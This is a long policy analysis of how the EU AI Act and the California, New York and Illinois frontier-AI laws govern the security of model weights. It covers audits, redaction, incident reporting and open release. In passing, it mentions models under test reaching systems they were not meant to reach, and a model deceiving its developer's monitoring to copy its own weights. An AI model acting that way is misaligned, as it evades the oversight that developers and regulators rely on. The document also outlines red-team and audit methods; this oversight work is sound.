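Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

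The AI Office's most useful power for checking weight security is the power to demand documents. Its evaluation power gives it access to a model through the model's interface or other technical means, including source code. This access is a good way to learn what the model can do, but protecting the weights from theft depends on servers, staff and buildings. The Act does not expressly let the Office enter a provider's data centre, so the Office will have to rely on logs, configuration records and outside reviewers' reports. It can fine a provider that supplies false or incomplete information.

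As of early December 2026, the Commission is not publicly known to have penalised any provider over weight security. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so this is weak evidence about how strict the Commission will be.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois will be the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The audit covers the framework duty, so the auditor must check whether the developer does what it has promised about its weights.

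The Illinois bill requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Safety expertise is different from security expertise, so a firm of researchers who test whether models give dangerous answers could meet that part of the definition without anyone who has tested a data centre's security by attacking it. The better reading is that an auditor must be competent in everything the framework covers, but a developer choosing between two bidders should still ask who will examine the key servers.

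The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor still has a reason to be lenient, because the developer chooses whom to hire the next year. The bill doesn't require developers to change auditors after a set number of years.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on site, without taking notes or copies. These restrictions are sensible for a document that shows where every copy of the weights is stored, but they make errors harder to catch because the auditor cannot recheck the document later. It is also unclear whether "materials" includes live systems. An auditor who gets only exported logs has to trust whoever exported them, so the contract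 should let the auditor watch the search that produces the logs.

#### What "substantially complied" allows

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Birch's engineers skipped a second approval during a busy month. If they skipped it for 6 copies out of 400, an auditor could reasonably call that substantial compliance and list the lapse as a deviation.

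Passing the audit would not protect Birch from a penalty, though. The penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and does not include the word "substantially". The Illinois Attorney General could use the auditor's list of deviations as evidence, and so could California's if Birch uses the same framework in both states.

Alder would also pass the audit, since it did everything it had promised. The audit duty doesn't require the auditor to judge whether encryption and access limits are enough to stop a criminal gang. The auditor could assess that only if Alder's framework made a promise about it, such as "our protections meet SL3".

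#### Who reads the result

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Under the engrossed bill (a version from before the final vote), officials who ask for access also get the report "with redactions". But the bill also exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to have some. A compliance team should check this wording in the signed act. Regardless of that wording, the developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, and the Attorney General could demand it in a lawsuit.

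The first auditors will have little history to examine, because the framework and audit duties begin on the same day. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit beforehand, which is especially good advice for weight security because a developer that finds forgotten copies of its weights in 2027 can delete them before it has to report them as deviations.

### California and New York without an audit

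California's officials have no routine way to find out whether a developer follows its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the policy group ARI, makes this criticism and argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that SB 53 specifies no threat model and does not mandate red-teaming. An official could therefore know that Alder encrypts its weights but have no basis for deciding whether encryption is enough.

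Officials can use the ban on misleading statements to check a developer's published claims against its practice. Before deploying a new model, a large frontier developer must publish a summary of the steps it has taken to follow its framework. If the summary claims that every copy of the weights is encrypted and an employee knows of one that isn't, the developer may have broken the ban, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can then demand documents under general powers that exist outside SB 53.

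Verification still depends on someone noticing a failure and reporting it. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A security engineer who guards the weights probably does, because unauthorised access to weights can be a critical safety incident. A data-centre technician who finds an unencrypted drive may not, and a contractor's employee has even weaker protection. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of any state law, which should help the technician, but only if they know that the developer promised to encrypt the drive.

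New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own, so employees there rely on the state's general labour law. It does have the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has enforced cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers since 2017 and requires their executives to certify compliance every year. The office could consider requiring a similar certificate from AI developers, if its rulemaking power extends that far, because executives usually ask questions about compliance before they sign.

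#### California's voluntary auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Neither law requires developers to hire a verification organisation or an auditor (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). California must set the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, and the registry starts in 2029.

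A developer's reason to volunteer is that a court may treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone later sues over harm. That mostly attracts developers who expect to pass. Newsom's proposals of 18 November would make third-party oversight mandatory, as Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reports, but they need legislation. (The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord are voluntary too.)

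#### Two studies of how the state laws are working

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify the claims. The study finds that the verification side is unfinished. California will need a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning enough qualified outsiders to check companies' claims, and it still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. These two problems are connected for weight security, because even an excellent auditor can verify little if a framework contains only a one-line promise to protect the weights.

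Several contributors to the study have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One now works for Anthropic, an adviser works for OpenAI, and another contributor works for the California agency that receives incident reports. The study discloses these affiliations, and its main criticism is unlikely to serve a developer's interests.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends the states' approach, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is persuasive for tests of dangerous capabilities, which can go out of date within months, but less so for weight security, because registries, access lists and encryption have been ordinary practice for decades. A rule requiring every developer to keep a list of its weight copies would not quickly become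 outdated.

### Penalties

| Law | Who brings the case | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

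Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day from 2027 for a missing or false disclosure statement, a short filing on matters such as ownership and contacts. The EU fine applies only to intentional or negligent violations, so a careful provider whose weights are stolen in an exceptional attack should not have to pay it.

The state penalties are small next to the cost of security. Suppose Cedar saves $40 million a year by leaving out measures that its framework promises. At the Illinois maximum, the Attorney General would have to prove 14 violations to take that money back:

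$1 million + 13 × $3 million = $40 million

Whether that is feasible depends on how a court counts violations. The Illinois bill does not settle whether a hundred unencrypted copies would be one violation or a hundred.

If Cedar has $4 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine is $120 million, which is less than the extra $150 million a year that SL4 costs in the earlier comparison. Withdrawal from the EU market is the stronger threat. If a quarter of Cedar's revenue comes from the EU, withdrawal would cost it $1 billion a year.

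### Testing one claim

Suppose Cedar's framework promises that "all weight copies are encrypted and registered", and its registry lists 40 copies. An auditor should ask for evidence from several sources, preferably ones that different teams control.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The registry as it stood on dates the auditor picks | Which copies staff recorded, and whether they kept the list up to date | Copies that nobody recorded |
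| Cloud bills and hardware purchase records | Storage that the security team has forgotten | What is stored there |
| A scan of all connected storage for very large files | Possible unregistered copies | Copies on a drive in a drawer |
| Raw data read from the disks that hold each copy | Whether the stored copy is readable without a key | Who can get the key |
| The key server's log | Which machines decrypted weights, and when | What happened to the weights afterwards |
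| Deletion records | That staff deleted a registered copy | That nobody duplicated it first |
| A dummy weight file that the auditor leaves on a server, unregistered | Whether Cedar's own checks find a stray copy | Whether they would find a disguised one |

Comparing these items usually reveals more than checking any one of them alone. If the key server gave a key to a machine missing from the registry, either the registry is incomplete or someone has moved a copy. A registry that looks perfect on audit day but has 15 entries dated the previous week suggests a hurried clean-up.

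An auditor can quickly test whether weights are encrypted by reading the raw data, because encrypted data looks like random noise. Unencrypted 16-bit weights have visible patterns, since most of the numbers are close to zero. Compressed files and four-bit weights look more like noise even without encryption, so for those the auditor should search for a known sequence from the model.

An auditor testing a claim that all 40 copies of a model's weights are encrypted should check every copy, which a script can do, because a thief needs only one unencrypted copy and a sample could miss it. If one copy is unencrypted and the auditor checks 10 at random, the chance of finding it is 25%. Even if four copies are unencrypted, a sample of 10 misses all of them about 30% of the time.

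Even then, the auditor can report only that every registered copy was encrypted on certain dates and that a search of connected storage found no other copies, which is less than Cedar promised. Cedar would do better to start with a narrower promise that an auditor can check in full, such as "we encrypt every registered copy and search all storage for unregistered ones each week".

### Testing against the attacker

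Cedar could pass every check in that table and still have its weights stolen by someone who takes over an authorised account. Red-teaming is a better test of whether the protections would stop the attackers described in Cedar's Security Goal.

A successful break-in is usually stronger evidence that security is weak than a failed attempt is that security is strong. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the auditor initially thinks Cedar's security is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a red team would get through weak security 60% of the time and strong security 10% of the time. If the team gets in, the probability that the security is weak rises from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If the team fails, the probability that the security is strong rises only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%.

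Testing is harder when a developer claims it can stop state attackers. RAND's OC4 attacker has 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. A red team might have five people and six weeks, and it cannot lawfully blackmail an engineer or tap an undersea cable. One remedy is to replace the months a spy would spend getting in with a head start, such as an employee's account and laptop, and measure how far the team gets before anyone notices. For attacks that nobody can lawfully test, the auditor needs advice from people who have worked against intelligence services.

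AI has made some of this testing cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest test network cost $168, so a developer could attack a replica of its own network hundreds of times for less than one consultant's visit would cost. The replica should contain no real weights, because models under test have often got into systems they were not supposed to reach.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

Much of the evidence that would convince an auditor would also help someone steal the weights. The registry shows where copies of the weights are stored, and a red team's report explains how to break in.

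The state laws let developers redact what they publish. In Illinois, for example, a developer may remove information when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The grounds for redaction are broad, and the developer decides when they apply. It could redact an embarrassing finding in good faith, such as that 12 copies of the weights had no owner, because the finding is also relevant to cybersecurity.

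Cryptographers have a rule of thumb, proposed by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a defence that would fail if described in general terms is weak to begin with. A developer can therefore safely publish its Security Goal, its rule that two people must approve each copy, and the share of copies that passed the last check. It has good reason to hide unrepaired flaws, the locations of copies, and the names of the people who hold keys.

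In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that companies' current claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She is writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI, where a rival laboratory or a university can use the evidence to improve its own safety work. Publishing evidence about weight security could also help thieves. But Cotra also argues that outsiders who see only the verdict cannot tell a tough investigator from a friendly one, and this applies just as well to security. An auditor could at least publish its methods, the number of days it spent and how many serious problems remained open.

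The nuclear industry has faced the same conflict for longer. US regulators run mock attacks on each nuclear power plant about every three years. They give Congress a public summary of the results and withhold the details.

#### Private reports and cleared assessors

Under the EU's approach, developers send the unredacted report to a regulator that must keep it confidential. This lets an official question the details, but it puts descriptions of many leading developers' defences in one place. Governments sometimes fail to protect such collections. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management admitted that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The AI Office can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive parts on the developer's premises, as auditors would under the Illinois bill.

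Cleared assessors would also keep the details on site. A government has vetted these inspectors, so they can read classified warnings about foreign attackers as well as the developer's records. The federal examiners proposed in November's hazard-level paper would be one example. Cleared assessors are the most promising way to find out whether protections would stop an attack by a state, because very few private auditors know what states can do. But vetting is slow, and governments would have to compete with developers to hire from a pool that may include only a few dozen people in a country with the right experience.

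#### Proof from hardware

Machines can provide some evidence without revealing much. Cedar could use attestation to show a regulator that every machine that received a decryption key last month was running an approved program, without disclosing where the machines are. Attestation can't account for weights copied out before the system was installed, and the TEE.fail attack shows that someone with physical access to a machine may be able to forge its attestation.

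Cedar could also send the regulator a hash of its registry every night. The regulator could not learn from the hash where the copies are, but the hash would no longer match the registry if Cedar later rewrote an old entry. An auditor could then trust that the registry for 3 March was written on 3 March, although someone could still have entered false information that day.

### What the unpublished evidence changed at Anthropic

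A recent case involving METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows how much redaction matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It lists model weight security among the controls meant to block a misbehaving model. Anthropic gave METR an internal version with material that the public one omits.

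Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low. They based that view mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

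A reader of the public version could have reached the same conclusion about risk while placing too much confidence in the monitoring. This matters for weight security because a developer that is safe because its models are not yet worth a state's effort to steal, or cannot yet copy themselves, will lose that safety as the models improve. Safety that comes from effective monitoring may last longer.

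Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its comments. But they worked from the internal report alone and did not inspect the monitoring themselves.

The next assessment drew on more of the company's internal information, but more was left out of the published version. In November, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the private report and other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in the public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just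 under two times, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed from it that the speedup was so close to double.

Weight security offers the same temptation. "Fewer than 5% of copies were unencrypted" is accurate when the figure is 4.9%.

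In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is more a commercial and strategic concern than a security one. METR was still allowed to tell readers that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. Illinois auditors should ask for the same right in their contracts. The bill requires the developer to explain its own redactions, but readers would learn more if the auditor also said whether the missing parts affected the verdict.

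Anthropic had begun to give outsiders more access before METR published any of these assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it would give six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also said it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Embedded assessors can see whether staff follow a practice day to day, which a yearly visit cannot show.

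Assessors also add to the number of insiders. At the yearly risk of 0.1% per person in the earlier example, giving six more people direct access to the weights would add about 0.6 percentage points to the total yearly risk. An assessor who checks weight security should therefore have access to the registry, the logs and the key server's records, but not to the weights.

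## Reporting stolen or tampered weights

If a thief copies a frontier model's weights, the developer usually does not have to tell California, New York or Illinois unless someone dies or is injured as a result. A developer that has signed the EU Code probably has to tell the AI Office within five days, even if nobody is harmed.

### What the states count as an incident

The three state laws require frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to report "critical safety incidents". The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers four kinds of event:

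- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

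The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill use the same definition. A theft of weights is reportable if it results in even one minor injury, but not if it results only in financial damage. If a gang used a stolen model to shut down a bank's payments for a week without injuring anyone, the item on weights would not apply.

The item on catastrophic risk covers financial damage above $1 billion, but only if the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A $5 billion cyberattack that the gang directed itself would probably not count. The theft alone would probably not count either, even if the weights were worth more than $1 billion, because the loss would not result from anything the model did.

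The item on deception has no injury condition. A developer may therefore have to report immediately if a model tricks the developer's monitoring to copy its own weights, but it doesn't have to report a spy who steals the weights the same way until someone is injured.

The definition also covers only frontier models. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fall below the 10^26 threshold, so the states would not require a report about those models' weights even after a death. California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents involving such models.

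#### How the injury condition got there

SB 53 did not originally have this condition for weights. In July 2025 the bill covered any unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a foundation model's weights, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The requirement of death or bodily injury was in the text by the time of a later California Assembly analysis.

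New York dropped a broader reporting duty in the same way. The RAISE Act as first signed required developers to disclose incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* explains, and it listed theft of weights among them. The replacement was based on California's law, City & State New York (2025) reported, and included that law's injury condition.

### Deadlines and recipients

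| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
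| All three, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovering the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after becoming aware of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. It also starts at a different point: a New York developer that has good grounds to believe an incident occurred cannot wait for a full investigation before reporting it.

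In Illinois, the framework and audit duties begin in 2028, but the engrossed bill does not delay the reporting section, so developers should be ready to report from 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, from the Illinois Senate Democrats, gives the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines for the signed law.

The 24-hour rule applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and a theft of weights is not such an incident until it has injured someone. Read literally, the rule would not require a developer to report a theft even if it learned that terrorists had its weights and planned to use them in an attack the next day.

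Read literally, the rule about imminent deaths still applies in some cases, for example when an attack has injured one person and threatens others, or when a model has deceived its developer. This weakens the objection that such a rule makes little sense if it has to wait for an injury. A developer should call the police about an imminent risk of death whether or not the rule requires it.

### Whether theft alone counts in the EU

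Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Secretly copying a model's weights fits only the category of serious harm to property, and a provider could argue that there was no such harm because it still has the original.

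The Code is stricter. Measure 9.3 sets a five-day limit for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The glossary in the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, defines exfiltration as access to weights or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor, and does not mention injury. Under the glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term covers, so a signatory can't easily argue that a particular theft was not serious.

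A signatory has two arguments against reporting. First, the glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so Measure 9.3 might only set deadlines for events that already meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. Second, the measure applies when the "involvement" of a model led to the breach, and a model stored on a disk plays no part in its own theft.

The Code is better read as requiring signatories to report exfiltration even if it causes no further harm. It sets separate deadlines for disrupted infrastructure (two days), deaths (10 days) and other serious harm (15 days), so the entry on exfiltration would add little if it also required one of those harms. Excluding human thieves would make the words "unauthorised actor" nearly pointless. A provider that has not signed the Code has a stronger case for not reporting, because only the Act's definition binds it.

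The five-day report can be incomplete. In it, the signatory covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the response, and records what it does not yet know. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has repaired the harm "if possible" and dealt with the remaining risk, even if the stolen weights are never recovered.

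### A foreign service copies the weights

Suppose that on 3 March 2027 Cedar's staff find that its servers have sent out far more data than customers paid for. Nobody is hurt, but the staff conclude that a foreign intelligence service has probably copied the weights.

Cedar should report to the AI Office by 8 March, because the Code covers breaches that a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood". Cedar does not have to report to any of the three states.

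Suppose that criminals obtain a copy and use it to attack a hospital, injuring several patients. On 10 September, investigators tell Cedar that the attackers used its model. Because the theft has now resulted in bodily injury, Cedar must report it to New York and Illinois by 13 September and to California by 25 September. The states would first hear of the theft more than six months after Cedar found it. If the attackers are about to attack another hospital, Cedar must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

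A stolen copy sends no logs back to Cedar, so Cedar may not learn that anyone used it to cause an injury.

### An employee alters the weights

In this case a Cedar engineer, without permission, retrains a model to weaken its refusals. The server compares the file's hash with the registry, finds a mismatch and does not load the file, so no customer uses the altered model.

None of the three states requires a report, because the change injured nobody. If the altered model had reached customers and given one of them instructions that led to an injury, Cedar would have had to report the modification in all three.

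In the EU, the result depends on what the engineer was allowed to do with the weights. If the engineer was not allowed to open them, the access alone fits the Code's definition of exfiltration, and Cedar should report within five days. The case is harder if the engineer was allowed to read the weights but not change them, because the definition doesn't mention modification. Cedar could treat the event as a "near miss", the Code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but did not. A near miss does not need its own report, but Cedar must reassess its safety and security framework if it suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

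Cedar would do better to report this too. The list of serious breaches is not exhaustive, and the Code's recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Intruders reach business systems but not weights

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration, sales, HR and IT. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a draft report in which Cathedral says the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

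Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) adds Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and of not disclosing all its testing.

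Both accounts can be true. Getting into an HR system is much easier than stealing a terabyte of guarded weights, but salaries and private messages would help a spy choose which engineer to bribe. An unnamed Trump administration official argued that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. Other companies share Anthropic's weakness. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone.

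On Anthropic's account, the intrusion was not a critical safety incident in any of the three states, since nobody reached the weights and nobody was injured. It probably did not require a report under the EU Code either. The Code's definition of exfiltration also covers a model's "associated assets", which could include source code but probably not staff messages about a model.

Ordinary data breach law might still apply to an intrusion like this. In California, a company that has to notify more than 500 residents of a breach must also tell the Attorney General within 15 days of notifying them, according to LexBlog's *California Amends Breach Notification Statute* (2025). The law covers only listed kinds of personal data, such as Social Security numbers, so it would not require a developer to report the theft of model weights alone.

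### Whether the bar should be so high

The best argument for the injury condition is that "unauthorized access" is very broad. It could include an engineer who opens a checkpoint the day after changing teams. Suppose ten developers each find 100 cases of unauthorized access a year, and one of the 1,000 is a real theft. If each report takes half a day to read, the state would need a little over two full-time officials. It could afford them, but after hundreds of harmless reports they might not read the one about the theft carefully.

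Developers also worry that a report would reveal their security weaknesses to attackers. The state laws address much of this concern by exempting incident reports from public records requests and requiring only basic facts, including a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Officials can forward a report to other agencies, but in California and Illinois they must first strongly consider the risk to the developer's cybersecurity.

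The yearly public summaries are harder to keep anonymous. In January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were xAI and OpenAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). If a summary had mentioned one stolen model then, readers could have inferred that it probably belonged to one of those two companies.

A broad reporting duty might also discourage developers from looking for thefts, since a company cannot report a theft it has not found. The EU does not treat a report as an admission of fault, which reduces this incentive but does not remove it.

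The argument against the condition is that a government cannot respond to a theft it doesn't know about. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that governments need alerts to step in before an incident becomes a catastrophe. After a theft, officials could warn hospitals and power companies, tell other developers about the flaw the thief used, and try to trace the copy. Most of these steps are useful only before the thief uses the model. According to SB 53's findings, reporting should inform authorities of "emerging risks", and a risk is past that stage once it has injured someone.

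The second argument is stronger, because a narrower trigger for reporting would prevent most false alarms. A state could require a report when a developer has good reason to believe that someone has copied weights outside its control or altered a deployed model. That rule would cover the foreign service but not the engineer who changed teams. Such events should be rare enough for officials to take each one seriously.

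### Other ways a government might find out

Federal law fills only part of the gap. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Most private companies have no such duty, and a theft that endangers the public may not be material to investors in a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent. Defence contractors must report some incidents within 72 hours, mainly those that affect defence information.

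A 2022 federal law will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA's 2024 draft rule counted a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, whether or not it caused injury, and covered many large technology companies. A compliance team should check whether the final rule is in force and whether it covers AI developers.

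The state laws also let officials accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of the state rule, if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report. This avoids duplicate paperwork but does not create a duty to report thefts that neither state nor federal rules cover.

A developer can voluntarily report a theft to the FBI at any time, and California's reporting channel is open to the public as well as companies. An employee who knows of a theft may have whistleblower protection, but only if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. A developer does not break SB 53 merely by failing to report a theft that injured nobody.

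A developer can also commit itself to reporting thefts. Cedar's California framework has to describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents, and Cedar could add a promise to tell the Office of Emergency Services within 72 hours of any probable theft of weights. The state could then penalise Cedar for breaking that promise. Few companies will volunteer for this, so for now a US developer that has signed the Code may have to report a theft to the EU within five days without ever having to report it to California.

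## Deciding whether to release the weights

A developer can end most of its duty to secure a model's weights by publishing them. The three state laws protect only "unreleased" weights, and the EU Code's security commitment stops once the weights are public. Other rules still apply to the decision to publish, and they are stricter in Europe than in the United States. A signatory to the Code must first conclude that the risk is acceptable, while the states mostly require disclosure.

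### How each duty ends

The laws in California, New York and Illinois are best read as treating weights as unreleased until the developer publishes them. Publication ends the duty only for the published version. Most developers also keep unpublished versions, such as the model before safety training or a test version that never refuses requests. The framework must still cover these versions, which would be more useful to a criminal than the public one.

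The *Code of Practice* (2025) ends its security commitment when the parameters are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". It does not specify who must publish them, so on a literal reading a thief who posted the weights online would end the developer's duty. A signatory should not rely on this reading, because the Code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves its purpose of reducing systemic risk, and tampering would remain a danger after the theft.

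A developer can also end its duty to secure a model's weights by deleting them, but developers have reasons to keep old models, such as repeating past experiments. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It has to secure them for that long unless it publishes them or an exemption applies.

Article 55 of the AI Act has no clause that ends the duty to secure the weights once the developer publishes them. Publication removes the reason to steal the weights, but an intruder could still replace the official download with an altered one. A developer should therefore protect its upload account and publish a hash of the file so that users can check their copies.

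### What still governs the decision to publish

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories may develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They write their own criteria but must add a safety margin for uncertainties such as later gains in capability and safeguards that stop working.

The margin should be much wider for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. If Cedar discovers a danger in a model that it sells through an interface, it can restrict or withdraw the model, as Measure 4.2 requires, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Cedar must also list in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would fail. If one of those conditions is likely, such as the arrival of better software for running AI agents, Cedar has a strong reason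 not to publish.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer will release the model. Few of the safeguards it lists would survive publication:

- Filters on requests and answers stay behind on the developer's servers.
- Training to refuse harmful requests goes out with the file, but users can remove it cheaply.
- Removing dangerous material from the training data lasts longer, because the model never learned it.

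Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering in 2025. Their filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, but could still use dangerous information in a prompt. Filtering is less promising against cyberattacks, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software will usually be good at finding flaws in it.

The state laws have no equivalent of Measure 4.2. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer must also describe in its framework how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy, and must follow that process. A developer could find a serious risk, disclose it, publish the weights anyway and still comply with these duties. New York's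 RAISE Act as first signed would have banned deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version that replaced it dropped the ban.

The states' reporting duty also has a gap, because it applies only to a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If Cedar sells a model through an interface in March and publishes the same weights in September, the model is neither new nor modified, so Cedar can argue that it owes no second report. Yet the risks have changed, because users can now retrain the model and Cedar can no longer monitor them. The Code is better here because a signatory must update its Model Report when its original justification no longer holds, and a justification that relied on filters and monitoring would not hold for published weights.

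### Guarding a file on Monday and publishing it on Tuesday

Suppose the developer Cedar keeps a model's weights on encrypted storage and requires two people to approve every copy. The next day, it posts the same weights for anyone to download, including spies, criminals and hobbyists. If the release is lawful, it seems odd that the law required Cedar to protect the weights so strictly the day before.

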